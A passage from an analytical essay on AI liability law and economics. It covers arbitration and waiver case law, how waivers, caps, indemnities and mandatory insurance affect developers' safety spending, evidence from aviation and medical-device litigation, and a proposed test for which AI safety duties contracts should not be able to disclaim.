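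The court took the same approach in *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012). A federal law on credit repair voided any waiver of consumers' rights and required companies to tell customers that they had "a right to sue". The court still sent the customers to arbitration because the statute didn't clearly rule it out.

Under these cases, the AI LEAD Act's ban on waiving "any right" would not stop arbitration by itself. Its ban on language that "proscribes any forum or procedure" is much stronger, since an arbitration clause keeps the customer out of court and a class-action waiver forbids a procedure. A developer would still argue that Congress would have used the word "arbitration" if it had wanted to prohibit it. The sponsors could remove the doubt by copying the 2022 law's term, "predispute arbitration agreement".

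### Why attorneys general can ignore the terms

A developer's contract with its users doesn't restrict the government. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), Waffle House had fired Eric Baker after he had a seizure at work. Baker had agreed to arbitrate any dispute, but the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had not. The Supreme Court let the commission sue in court, even for money that would go to Baker. In the *Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases* (2023), a California appeals court applied the same reasoning to the state's attorney general and labor commissioner, rejecting Uber's argument that its drivers' arbitration agreements bound those officials.

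The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 are in the same position. OpenAI's users accepted its arbitration clause and liability cap, but the states didn't.

Public enforcement therefore protects a safety duty even if every user has waived the right to sue over it, but it often pays victims very little. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can seek an order to stop the conduct and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The law also allows restitution, which returns what people paid, but not damages for their injuries. The gas heater subscriber might get back the $15 monthly fee and still have $400,000 in uncompensated losses.

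SB 1047 would have let the attorney general recover damages as well. A legislature that doesn't want thousands of private lawsuits could revive that idea and require the state to pass the money on to the people who were hurt. Those people would then depend on the attorney general's willingness to sue, and an office with a limited budget is more likely to pursue an attack that kills 200 people than one exploded heater.

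## How waivers affect spending on safety

Attorneys general can't pursue every accident, so a developer's spending on safety depends heavily on what it expects to pay victims and how much more customers will pay for a safer model. Waivers and indemnities change that calculation, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose an AI model has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and a safeguard costing $40 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard would prevent an average of $100 million in harm a year, well above its cost. Assume for now that the developer is strictly liable and cares only about profit. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it buys the safeguard, because spending $40 million a year saves it an average of $100 million.

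Developers also have motives other than profit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) often treats AI companies as purely profit-seeking, but describes this as a worst-case assumption because the people who run and work for these companies also care about the effects of their products.

### Customers who have waived their claims

Suppose everyone the model could hurt is a subscriber who has signed an enforceable waiver. The developer would pay victims nothing, but skipping the safeguard could still cost it money, because subscribers who bear the harm themselves should pay more for a safer model. If they understood the risk perfectly, together they would pay an extra $100 million a year, and the developer would buy the safeguard.

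If customers see only a quarter of the risk, they would pay only $25 million extra for the safety measure, and the developer doesn't buy it. The economist Michael Spence analyzed this problem in 1977. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) summarizes his result, which is that competing sellers who aren't liable will take the wrong amount of care if customers misjudge safety, and that strict liability corrects this.

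A developer gains even less from spending on safety if customers know that AI models are dangerous but can't tell which developers are careful. Shavell (1980) explains this with restaurants in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Diners may know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, but if they can't see which kitchens are clean, a clean restaurant can't charge more than a dirty one. Shavell concludes that courts shouldn't let the restaurant argue in this situation that its customers assumed the risk. A developer that relies on a waiver is making essentially the same argument.

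AI customers are in much the same position as the diners. Askell and colleagues compare them to people trying to judge the safety of aviation software. Developers could help by publishing their test results. In theory, if honest disclosure costs nothing, the safest company discloses first, then the next safest, until customers treat silence as a bad sign. This works only if customers can believe the published results, so a ban on false safety claims matters even more where waivers are enforceable.

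Even well-informed customers don't completely solve the problem. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (2020) points out that companies design safety for the customer who is undecided about buying. If the subscribers closest to canceling a repair app use it only to choose paint, the developer has more reason to please them than the subscribers who rely on it for gas heaters.

Waivers also weaken a developer's reasons to warn people after a release. Daughety and Reinganum consider a company that learns, after selling a product, how much harm it will do. If the company isn't liable, it has no reason to tell customers who have already paid. An AI developer may even have a reason not to warn subscribers, who might cancel. In their analysis, a duty to warn works better than strict liability when lawsuits are moderately expensive, because warned customers stop using the product and nobody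 has to sue.

### Strangers and developers that can't pay

Now suppose all the victims are strangers who never signed the waiver, like the people killed in the biological attack. The waiver then has no effect. A developer able to pay $10 billion buys the safeguard. But if the developer can pay only $3 billion, it loses no more than that even when the judgment is larger. The safeguard then saves it only $30 million a year (1% of $3 billion), so the developer doesn't buy the safeguard.

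*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) describes a power company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose no more than its assets. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk and spend too little on making it safe.

A liability cap has a similar effect on customers' claims. If the caps in all customer contracts total $500 million, the safeguard saves the developer at most $5 million a year in payments to customers.

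The result changes if the developer is liable only for negligence. Suppose a court would find it negligent without the safeguard but not with it. Going without the safeguard then costs the $3 billion developer an average of $60 million a year (2% of $3 billion), while buying it removes the liability. The developer therefore spends the $40 million. Shavell found that a negligence rule often gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care lets them escape liability rather than just making it less likely.

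This is a good argument for negligence over strict liability when a developer couldn't pay for the worst accidents, but it depends on victims being able to prove that the developer skipped the safeguard. If they could prove it only half the time, skipping the safeguard would cost the developer an average of $30 million, and the developer would skip it.

Weil's objection to negligence also applies here, since a careful developer has no reason to consider the risk that remains. Suppose the model is worth $80 million a year to the developer and its customers together, after the cost of the safeguard. The remaining 1% chance of disaster costs strangers an average of $100 million, so it would be better to withdraw the model. Under negligence, a developer that has bought the safeguard owes nothing for that harm, so it keeps selling. Shavell's 1980 article makes the same point about taxi drivers,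 who carry too many passengers if they drive carefully and don't pay for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability would make a rich developer withdraw the model, but the $3 billion developer would keep selling it without the safeguard.

The effect of liability also depends on whether a safeguard makes an accident less likely or less severe, a distinction drawn in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005). Suppose the safeguard leaves the chance of an attack at 2% but cuts the damage from $10 billion to $5 billion, perhaps by detecting the attack partway through. It still prevents an average of $100 million in harm, but a strictly liable developer with $3 billion saves nothing by using it, because it goes bankrupt either way. Liability may therefore give such a developer no reason to limit the damage from a disaster, even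 though it gives some reason to prevent one.

### Indemnities from rich and poor deployers

Suppose the attacker reached the model through a deployer that had promised to reimburse the developer for all of its liability. The deployer might be a bank that can pay $10 billion or a two-person company with almost nothing. The table shows how much the safeguard is worth each year to a strictly liable developer, and whether the developer would pay $40 million for it. It assumes the bank must pay claims as they come due, rather than only refund what the developer has already paid.

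| Indemnity | Developer can pay $10 billion | Developer can pay $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million: buys | $30 million: doesn't buy |
| From a bank that sees the safeguard's full benefit | $100 million: buys | $100 million: buys |
| From a bank that sees a quarter of the benefit | $25 million: doesn't buy | $25 million: doesn't buy |
| From a two-person company | Almost $100 million: buys | About $30 million: doesn't buy |

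If a bank indemnifies the developer, the developer loses nothing in a disaster, so it buys the safeguard only if the bank will pay enough extra for a safer model. A bank that can't judge the safeguard won't pay that much, so the indemnity stops a rich developer from buying a safeguard it would otherwise have bought. But an indemnity from a well-informed bank makes a poor developer safer, because the bank has enough money to pay the victims and a reason to insist on the safeguard.

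Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied a similar problem with products such as guns. They found that customers who can pay for the harm they cause should bear all the liability, because they will then use the product carefully and demand a safe design. If customers can't pay, the manufacturer should usually cover the shortfall. Under the same rule, an AI developer could shift its liability to a deployer that can pay, such as a bank, but would remain responsible for whatever a small deployer couldn't pay.

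Their result depends on customers being able to see how safe the product is and manufacturers being unable to control how people use it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers is in nearly the opposite position, since it can monitor the model's use but deployers can't easily judge the model's safety. The same reasoning favors keeping more liability with that developer, even if the deployer is rich. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like a gun maker because it can't monitor how people use the model.

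Hay and Spier also show how making manufacturers pay for harm their customers cause can backfire. For example, a product might cost $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other values it at $310.01 and will cause $300 of harm that he can't pay for. If the manufacturer isn't liable, it charges $10 and everyone buys. If it is liable, it has to charge $13 to cover the average harm, so the harmless customers stop buying. The price then rises to $310, and only the dangerous customer buys. The net benefit to society falls from $296.02 to one cent.

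If an AI developer couldn't tell its customers apart, as the example assumes of the manufacturer, liability for misuse could similarly price students and small businesses out of a model while criminals kept paying. But a developer can limit access instead of charging everyone for the risk that a few create.

### A 2026 model of the AI supply chain

If developers and deployers can adjust their prices, it may not matter which of them is liable. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches this conclusion in an economic model with one developer and several competing deployers. The companies act in this order:

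1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety.
2. It negotiates a fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much to add to the developer's safety work.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell.

AI lowers deployers' production costs, but accidents lead to fines and damage their reputations. Accidents become rarer as the developer and deployers collect more data for safety training, with diminishing returns. A deployer's cost per unit sold is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the developer's safety data and k is the deployer's own. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's data suits each deployer's needs less well than the deployer's own, and β measures how quickly extra data helps. The term a covers production costs and the cost of accidents that no amount of data would prevent, while b scales the cost that more data can reduce.

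Deployers spend less on safety when the developer spends more, but total safety never falls as a result. Competition makes deployers spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

The developer may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the $40 million safeguard is worth $20 million to each of five deployers. The developer buys it if it can capture half of that $100 million through higher fees, but not if it can capture only 30%, even though the deployers together would have paid the full cost. Flat subscription fees let the developer capture more than fees that rise with use, so they lead to more spending on safety.

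In Tsoy's basic model, only deployers pay for accidents. If a regulator moves some of that liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same. On this view, banning indemnities would be pointless, because a developer that couldn't make deployers pay after an accident would charge them more in advance.

That is a serious objection to bills that void indemnities, but its assumptions often don't hold for frontier AI. Tsoy's analysis assumes that every company can pay what it owes and that deployers know how much the developer has spent on safety when they negotiate. The table above shows how an indemnity can change the outcome if the deployer sees only a quarter of the safeguard's benefit. Small deployers also accept standard terms instead of negotiating. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks as well. The result is therefore most convincing for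 routine errors in products sold by large, well-informed companies.

Adding new liability, rather than moving existing liability, can raise or lower safety spending. It gives the companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, so they gain less by investing in it. Spending rises if safety data can prevent most of the accidents that the new liability covers. In this analysis, a legal minimum level of safety never lowers total safety spending, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

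### The case for enforceable waivers

Waivers can save customers money because lawsuits are expensive. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell question whether product liability is worth its cost for widely sold products. They argue that customers and regulators already push companies toward safety, and that many victims have insurance. They estimate that legal and administrative costs are about a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

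This table applies that estimate to the version of the example where all the victims are customers and the developer can pay in full. The figures are averages in millions of dollars a year.

| Rule | Safeguard | Harm | Legal costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no waivers | 40 | 100 | 100 | 240 |
| Waivers, customers see a quarter of the risk | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Waivers, customers see all of the risk | 40 | 100 | 0 | 140 |
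| Negligence, no waivers | 40 | 100 | 0 | 140 |

Strict liability makes the AI model safer but costs more overall than letting poorly informed customers waive their claims. Strict liability would be the better rule only if legal costs were below $60 million a year.

Negligence does much better because a developer that has bought the safeguard isn't liable, so victims who know this have little reason to sue. Some would sue anyway, and the parties would argue about what counts as careful, but negligence still beats the waiver if those disputes cost less than $60 million. The expense of lawsuits is therefore a stronger objection to non-waivable strict liability than to a non-waivable duty of reasonable care.

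Customers pay for developers' liability through higher prices. Someone who uses a chatbot only to write birthday poems might sensibly prefer a cheaper subscription without the right to sue, and a bank with its own insurance might accept a liability cap for a discount. Ideally, developers would sell versions with and without these limits and let customers choose.

But the market may not produce that choice. Without the safeguard, customers face $200 million in expected harm. If they recognize only a quarter of that harm, they would pay at most $50 million extra for a promise of full compensation. Keeping that promise would cost the developer $140 million, even if it bought the safeguard and paid every claim without a dispute. So no developer would offer the promise at a price customers would accept, although customers would be better off with it.

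The case for waivers is also weaker when third parties are at risk. Polinsky and Shavell argue that companies should pay for harm to third parties, since only customers can protect themselves by paying less for a dangerous product. The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky reply that it can be very hard to separate customers from third parties. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a smoker whose family breathes the smoke at home. People harmed by an AI model can be just as hard to classify, such as a subscriber's child who follows its advice or an employee who uses a company account. Goldberg and Zipursky also defend liability as a way for injured people to hold a wrongdoer to account, which neither a lower price nor an insurance payment does.

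Waivers also do less damage when the same safeguard protects both customers and strangers. Suppose a $40 million safeguard would prevent $100 million in harm, 20% of it to strangers and 80% to customers who have waived their claims. The safeguard saves the developer $20 million in payments to strangers. If customers recognize only a quarter of their own risk, they will pay another $20 million for the safeguard, which just covers its cost. If strangers would suffer a larger share of the harm and the developer can pay their claims, it buys the safeguard despite the waivers. Waivers are therefore most dangerous where nearly all the victims are customers, as when a chatbot encourages its users to harm themselves, and matter much less for biological attacks, where most victims would be strangers.

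The best liability rule also depends on competition. Polinsky and Rogerson's *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (1983) found that strict liability works best in a competitive market whose customers underestimate the risk, but that negligence, or even no liability, may be better if sellers have great market power. A company with few rivals already charges too much and sells too little, and liability raises its price further. This reasoning could apply to an industry with only a handful of leading developers, but it is a poor argument for waivers where each extra sale also endangers strangers. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises a related concern that liability discourages new products even when they are safer than the old ones.

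### Mandatory insurance

A developer with $3 billion has little reason to insure against a $10 billion disaster, because 70% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear. Legislators could require the developer to buy insurance anyway, as most American states do for drivers.

Suppose the law makes the developer insure the $7 billion it can't pay itself, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $140 million a year without the safeguard and $70 million with it. The developer also saves $30 million on its own share of the expected loss, so the safeguard is again worth $100 million to the developer, which buys it.

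This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has the safeguard. If it can't, the insurer charges $140 million either way. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that the insurance then makes the developer less careful than before, partly because paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. The developer has $2.86 billion left after paying, so the safeguard saves it only $28.6 million. If the law required insurance for the whole $10 billion, the safeguard would save the developer nothing.

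Insurers can check some AI precautions fairly easily, such as whether monitoring software is running and who has access to the model's weights. They would find it much harder to judge whether a developer's tests were thorough or whether its managers would listen to bad news. A law that requires insurance should therefore let insurers inspect developers.

Legislators could instead require a minimum level of assets. In the example, a strictly liable developer with more than $4 billion buys the safeguard even without insurance. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always below the full harm, because each increase excludes some companies whose products do more good than harm. For AI, a high minimum would also protect the largest developers from smaller competitors.

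Some insurers, by contrast, are moving to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest lets an insurer remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) linked to generative AI from a general business liability policy. A narrower one removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

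If the repair app's insurer adds the broadest Verisk exclusion, the app's owner has no coverage for the gas explosion under that policy. The subscriber, the bystander and any developer relying on the owner's indemnity may then collect very little from the owner. A law requiring insurance would also effectively ban any AI product that no insurer would cover, unless the government provided the coverage.

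A regulator could avoid this problem by ordering the developer to install the safeguard, which works even if the developer has little money. But the regulator may not know which safeguards are worth their cost. Liability has weaknesses too, because victims may never sue and companies may be unable to pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) weighs these weaknesses against the regulator's lack of information and finds that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation.

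## Evidence from other industries and from experiments on contract terms

In theory, a company takes less care when a contract or a statute protects it from lawsuits. Researchers have tested this in industries where the law, or the number of lawsuits, changed suddenly. Much of the evidence comes from small planes and medical devices, and the results are mixed.

### Small planes

By the early 1990s, American manufacturers of small planes faced lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech had stopped making such planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. Owners of older planes lost their right to sue manufacturers, much as if they had all signed a waiver.

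Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008) used the age limit to study accidents in a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. It compared planes over and under 18 before and after the act. When owners could no longer sue, a plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%. Planes that turned 18 after the act showed almost the same drop. The version published in 2012 puts the drop at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

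This evidence is only about owners, because the manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier, and losing their liability couldn't make the designs any worse. Owners retired old planes sooner, flew less at night and had their planes inspected more often. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for an accident.

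The effect on serious accidents is less certain. Helland and Tabarrok estimated in 2008 that the act prevented about 58 deaths a year, but that assumes the prevented accidents would have been as deadly as the rest. When they separated accidents by severity, they found a drop only in minor ones. Tabarrok's later summary reports that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also fell. Helland and Tabarrok also warn that aviation is heavily regulated and that aircraft owners have plenty of safety information, so customers in other industries might not become more careful.

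In AI, the deployer is the closest equivalent to the plane's owner. If the repair app's owner can't recover its losses from the developer, it has more reason to test the model's answers about gas and to leave the filters on. A bystander can't take these precautions. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, a developer can keep changing a model that it runs on its own computers. A waiver could therefore make the deployer more careful but the developer less careful, and the aviation study measured only the customer's side.

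Liability can also affect safety by driving products off the market. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to the industry's liability costs, which rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 as lawsuits against manufacturers increased. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The link between liability and sales is the hardest part to establish, because the recessions of the early 1980s also hurt sales.

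### A supplier that left the market

Vitek was the leading American producer of jaw implants in the 1980s. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of plastic from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from jaw implants. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

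DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the center of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or producing the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

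Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not weigh this against the injuries patients avoided because fewer new implants reached the market, so we can't tell from the study whether patients were worse off overall.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where harms are hard to predict and many companies building products are small enough to go bankrupt. An AI developer, like DuPont, sells one general-purpose product to thousands of businesses, and it could refuse to serve the riskiest of them. But DuPont supplied a generic material and warned implant makers to rely on their own medical judgment, whereas the developer's model writes the answer about the gas heater. The 1998 exemption would be a poor precedent for protecting the developer, because it doesn't cover a supplier that helped design the product.

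The episode is more useful as a warning about banning indemnities. Many of the suppliers that kept selling to implant makers demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance or other assets to honor them. If the law had voided those indemnities, some of these suppliers would presumably have left too. An AI developer that couldn't obtain an indemnity might likewise stop serving small medical companies. Voiding indemnities only for the developer's own carelessness would carry less of this risk. An equivalent rule for implant suppliers would still have let a supplier of sound plastic seek reimbursement for its legal defense costs.

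### Lawsuits over medical devices

Lawsuits against the company that designed a product seem to do less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced mass litigation over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to introduce another device of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered from around the second year after it ended. The company's other product lines didn't suffer.

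The devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation also seem to have been safer, because deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems later reported with them. Companies also filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits continued. This evidence is limited because Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device. Doctors might also have avoided using a controversial type of device on their sickest patients, which would make the later devices look safer than they were.

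Part of the delay seems to be a side effect of the legal process. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the other side may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. An AI developer could face the same problem if improving its filter for gas questions looked like an admission that the old one was inadequate.

Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits depend on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device report many problems in summaries that it didn't publish, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Public reports made litigation more likely, but unpublished ones did not. If AI developers report incidents only to regulators, victims may not know they have a case, even if no contract can remove their right to sue.

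In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law injury claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals then rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones. Manufacturers evidently cared about liability, but we can't tell from the number of approvals whether the extra devices helped or hurt patients.

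*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined what happened when the FDA loosened its requirements for certain established devices. Severe incidents didn't increase overall, and they declined where liability was higher. Liability may therefore partly substitute for approval before sale, which few AI models go through. But the FDA chose device types whose hazards it already understood, and nobody understands the hazards of a new frontier model that well.

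### Improving a product or abandoning it

A manufacturer can respond to liability by making its product safer or by withdrawing it. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found signs of both responses among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research and development spending, relative to the company's size, by 15%. At very high levels, liability reduced innovation. The study compared companies with different liability insurance costs at one point in time, so some of the relationship may run the other way, because a company that launches more new products may have to pay more for insurance.

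This pattern fits the studies of planes and implants. A device company with a profitable product can pay for a safer design and keep selling the product. DuPont's possible losses were thousands of times what it earned from jaw implants, so no improvement in its plastic could have made that business worthwhile.

Customers can also push a company to improve its product without any change in liability law. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans, because its staff had set the scanners wrongly. The news alarmed patients and hospitals across the country. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents on features that control or reduce radiation afterwards more than doubled relative to patents on other features of radiation devices. Some manufacturers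 added simple alerts, and others revived a long-neglected image reconstruction method that needed much less radiation but was slower and produced poorer pictures.

The comparison may exaggerate the increase, since the scandal could also have reduced research on the other features. Galasso and Luo tried different comparison groups and still found a rise. The study supports the argument that well-informed customers can make a company careful even if they have waived their claims. But hospitals employ experts and can compare scanners by radiation dose, whereas chatbot subscribers have no such number.

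Whether abandoning a product makes people safer depends on what they use instead. If a developer blocks all questions about gas heaters, some subscribers will call a technician, but others may turn to a downloadable model with no safeguards, much as some pilots turned to homebuilt planes. By contrast, liability would be a success if it persuaded every developer to stop offering a model that can design new pathogens.

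A state law may also have a different effect from a national one. Galasso and Luo describe research by Helland and colleagues (2018) on drug companies, which had to charge the same price everywhere. If one small state moves liability from doctors to manufacturers, the price there hardly changes but doctors bear less of the risk, so they may prescribe more of a dangerous drug. Similarly, if a small state voided developers' liability caps, deployers there might buy more of a risky model at an unchanged price.

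### What void terms do to the people who read them

These studies all concern what happens when the law changes who pays. A waiver can also affect behavior when it has no legal force. In an early experiment, Dennis Stolle and Andrew Slain (1997) found that people were less inclined to seek compensation if their contract contained a clause excusing the company from liability. The experiment measured only what people said they would do.

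Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested how unenforceable lease terms affect tenants in Massachusetts. The tenants imagined renting an apartment in Boston and signed a randomly assigned lease. Some leases contained a term that Massachusetts law prohibits, while others contained a lawful term or didn't mention the issue. Furth-Matzkin then described a problem with the apartment and asked the tenants what they would do. Those with the unlawful term were about eight times as likely as those with the lawful term to say they would bear a cost that was the landlord's responsibility.

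In a second experiment, tenants whose lease contained the unlawful term were also less likely to look up their rights online than tenants whose lease didn't address the issue. The lease still influenced those who did search. In a third experiment, giving tenants accurate information about their rights greatly reduced the term's effect, although Furth-Matzkin doubts that people absorb such notices as well in real life.

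A term that hardly anyone reads before buying can still do a lot of harm, because people consult the contract later, when something has gone wrong. Furth-Matzkin cites a study which found that only one or two of every thousand people buying software online looked at the license first. An AI developer's liability cap may therefore deter many injured subscribers from making a claim, even if it deters few people from subscribing.

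The experiments are limited because the tenants weren't risking their own money and the researcher showed them the lease. The effect is probably weaker for serious injuries. A subscriber with $400,000 in losses is likely to see a lawyer, who will know if the cap is void and may work for a share of the damages. The subscriber who wasted $3,000 replacing a working heater may read the terms and give up. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people a chatbot's actual terms and varying only the liability clause.

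Void terms are common in leases. Furth-Matzkin collected 70 residential leases from Massachusetts and found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of them, according to the legal review site Jotwell. That sample was small and came mostly from students, but a later and much larger study of Philadelphia leases points to the same conclusion. Two professors examined 170,000 leases there from 2005 to 2019 and found that the terms had become much more favorable to landlords, as Axios reported in *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021).

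The main reason was copying. According to *Leases as Forms*, landlords increasingly adopted shared forms written by nonprofit landlord associations and later available online for a small fee. These forms were generally worse for tenants than the leases they replaced. Small AI deployers can copy a large developer's terms just as easily, including clauses that are void where their own customers live.

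### Prohibiting the clause as well as voiding it

A company profits from keeping a void clause if the clause still discourages claims. Suppose the repair app's bad advice costs 1,000 subscribers $3,000 each, and the law in their country voids the app's liability cap for such losses. If 600 of them still don't claim because of the cap, the company saves $1.8 million. A court that refuses to enforce the cap can help only the subscribers who do claim.

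A legislature therefore has to prohibit the clause itself and attach a penalty. The AI LEAD Act would do this by letting people sue over a forbidden term. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed $1.8 million to make the clause unprofitable. The penalty should not depend on how many victims complain, because the clause works by keeping them quiet. A fine for each customer who received the term would avoid that problem. Enforcement should also be easier than with leases, because AI companies publish their terms online, where an attorney general can read them before anyone is hurt.

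Companies could try to avoid the penalty by limiting liability only "to the extent permitted by law". That wording is accurate, but an injured subscriber can't learn from it what the law permits. A better rule would require the company to state which claims customers can still bring, for instance that they can recover in full for bodily injury caused by the company's negligence. Furth-Matzkin's third experiment suggests that such a notice would help, but not that it could replace the penalty.

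The penalty should apply only to terms that a statute clearly forbids. A California developer can't yet know whether a court would enforce a negligence waiver for a chatbot, and it would be unfair to fine the developer for guessing wrong. A cap on damages for fraud is different because the law already clearly forbids it.

### Catastrophes without an accident record

None of this evidence shows how much liability would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Helland and Tabarrok could detect an 11% change in accidents because the American planes in their data had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone. There is no comparable record of AI disasters.

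Even a very large effect could be hard to detect for decades. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a new liability rule cuts that to 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe over 20 years would be about 13% without the rule and 37% with it. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule had worked, and a single catastrophe would be weak evidence that it had failed.

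Results for ordinary accidents may not carry over to catastrophes either. The precautions that prevent a bumpy landing are different from those that prevent a fatal crash, and a filter that catches bad advice about gas does nothing to protect model weights from theft. Medical device companies could also usually survive the lawsuits against them and go on to sell safer products, but a developer that goes bankrupt after its first catastrophe would have no chance to make similar improvements.

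Researchers can still measure whether developers spend more on testing, fix known weaknesses faster or tighten access to dangerous abilities after a state voids their liability caps. Comparing states would be difficult because developers usually offer the same model everywhere, so the best comparison may be between developers that the law covers and those that it exempts. Such a study would show whether the law changed what developers do, but estimating how many catastrophes those changes prevent would still depend on engineering tests and expert judgment.

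## Which duties should be beyond disclaimer

Legislators can't wait for statistics on AI catastrophes before they decide which duties a contract may remove. Voiding every waiver would make some customers pay for protection they don't need, but enforcing them all could leave the gas heater subscriber with $180. Five questions can help legislators decide which waivers to void. Judges and economists have relied on similar questions separately, but no court or statute combines these five into one test.

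1. Do the people who bear the harm sign the contract? If they don't, no waiver can remove their claims, so the law has to settle whether the developer owes them a duty and which company finally pays.
2. Can the other party see and price the risk? A customer that understands a risk can demand a discount for accepting it.
3. Can anyone but the developer prevent it? If not, an indemnity moves the cost to a company that can do nothing to reduce it.
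4. Is the harm bodily, or too large to compensate? Damages don't bring anyone back to life, and they can't fully deter a developer that would go bankrupt before paying them.
5. Can a statute state the duty precisely enough to enforce? A jury can apply a vague duty of reasonable care after an accident, but a regulator shouldn't fine companies for breaking a rule they couldn't have understood.

The table applies these questions to a model that runs on computers the developer controls. In the last column, "duty" means the state should be able to punish a breach regardless of any contract. "Claim" means no contract should reduce what an injured person can recover, and "cost" means the developer shouldn't be able to pass its own share of the cost to a deployer.

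| Duty | Do victims sign? | Can customers price the risk? | Can others prevent it? | Bodily or uncompensable harm? | Precise? | What the law should fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Rarely | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Duty, claim and cost |
| Truthful disclosure | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Duty, claim and cost |
| Security of model weights | Rarely | No | Only the hosting company | Possibly | Mostly | Duty and cost; the claim is close |
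| Incident reports | Sometimes | No | No | Often | Yes | Duty and cost |
| Later warnings | Often | No | No | Often | Mostly | Duty, claim and cost |
| Correcting or withdrawing a dangerous model | Often | Only after a warning | Partly | Yes | With a clear trigger | All three, but the duty is close |
| Accuracy for a customer's task | Usually | Businesses often can | Yes | Sometimes | No | Only claims for bodily injury |
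| Uptime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Nothing |
| Copyright indemnity | The customer does | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Nothing |

### Misuse safeguards and model weights

The duty to maintain safeguards against misuse most needs protection from disclaimers. Most people killed in a biological attack would never have signed the developer's terms, customers can't tell a strong filter from a weak one, and no developer could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic. Deployers can help prevent misuse by leaving filters on, so the law should void their agreements to indemnify the developer only to the extent that the developer's own failures caused the harm.

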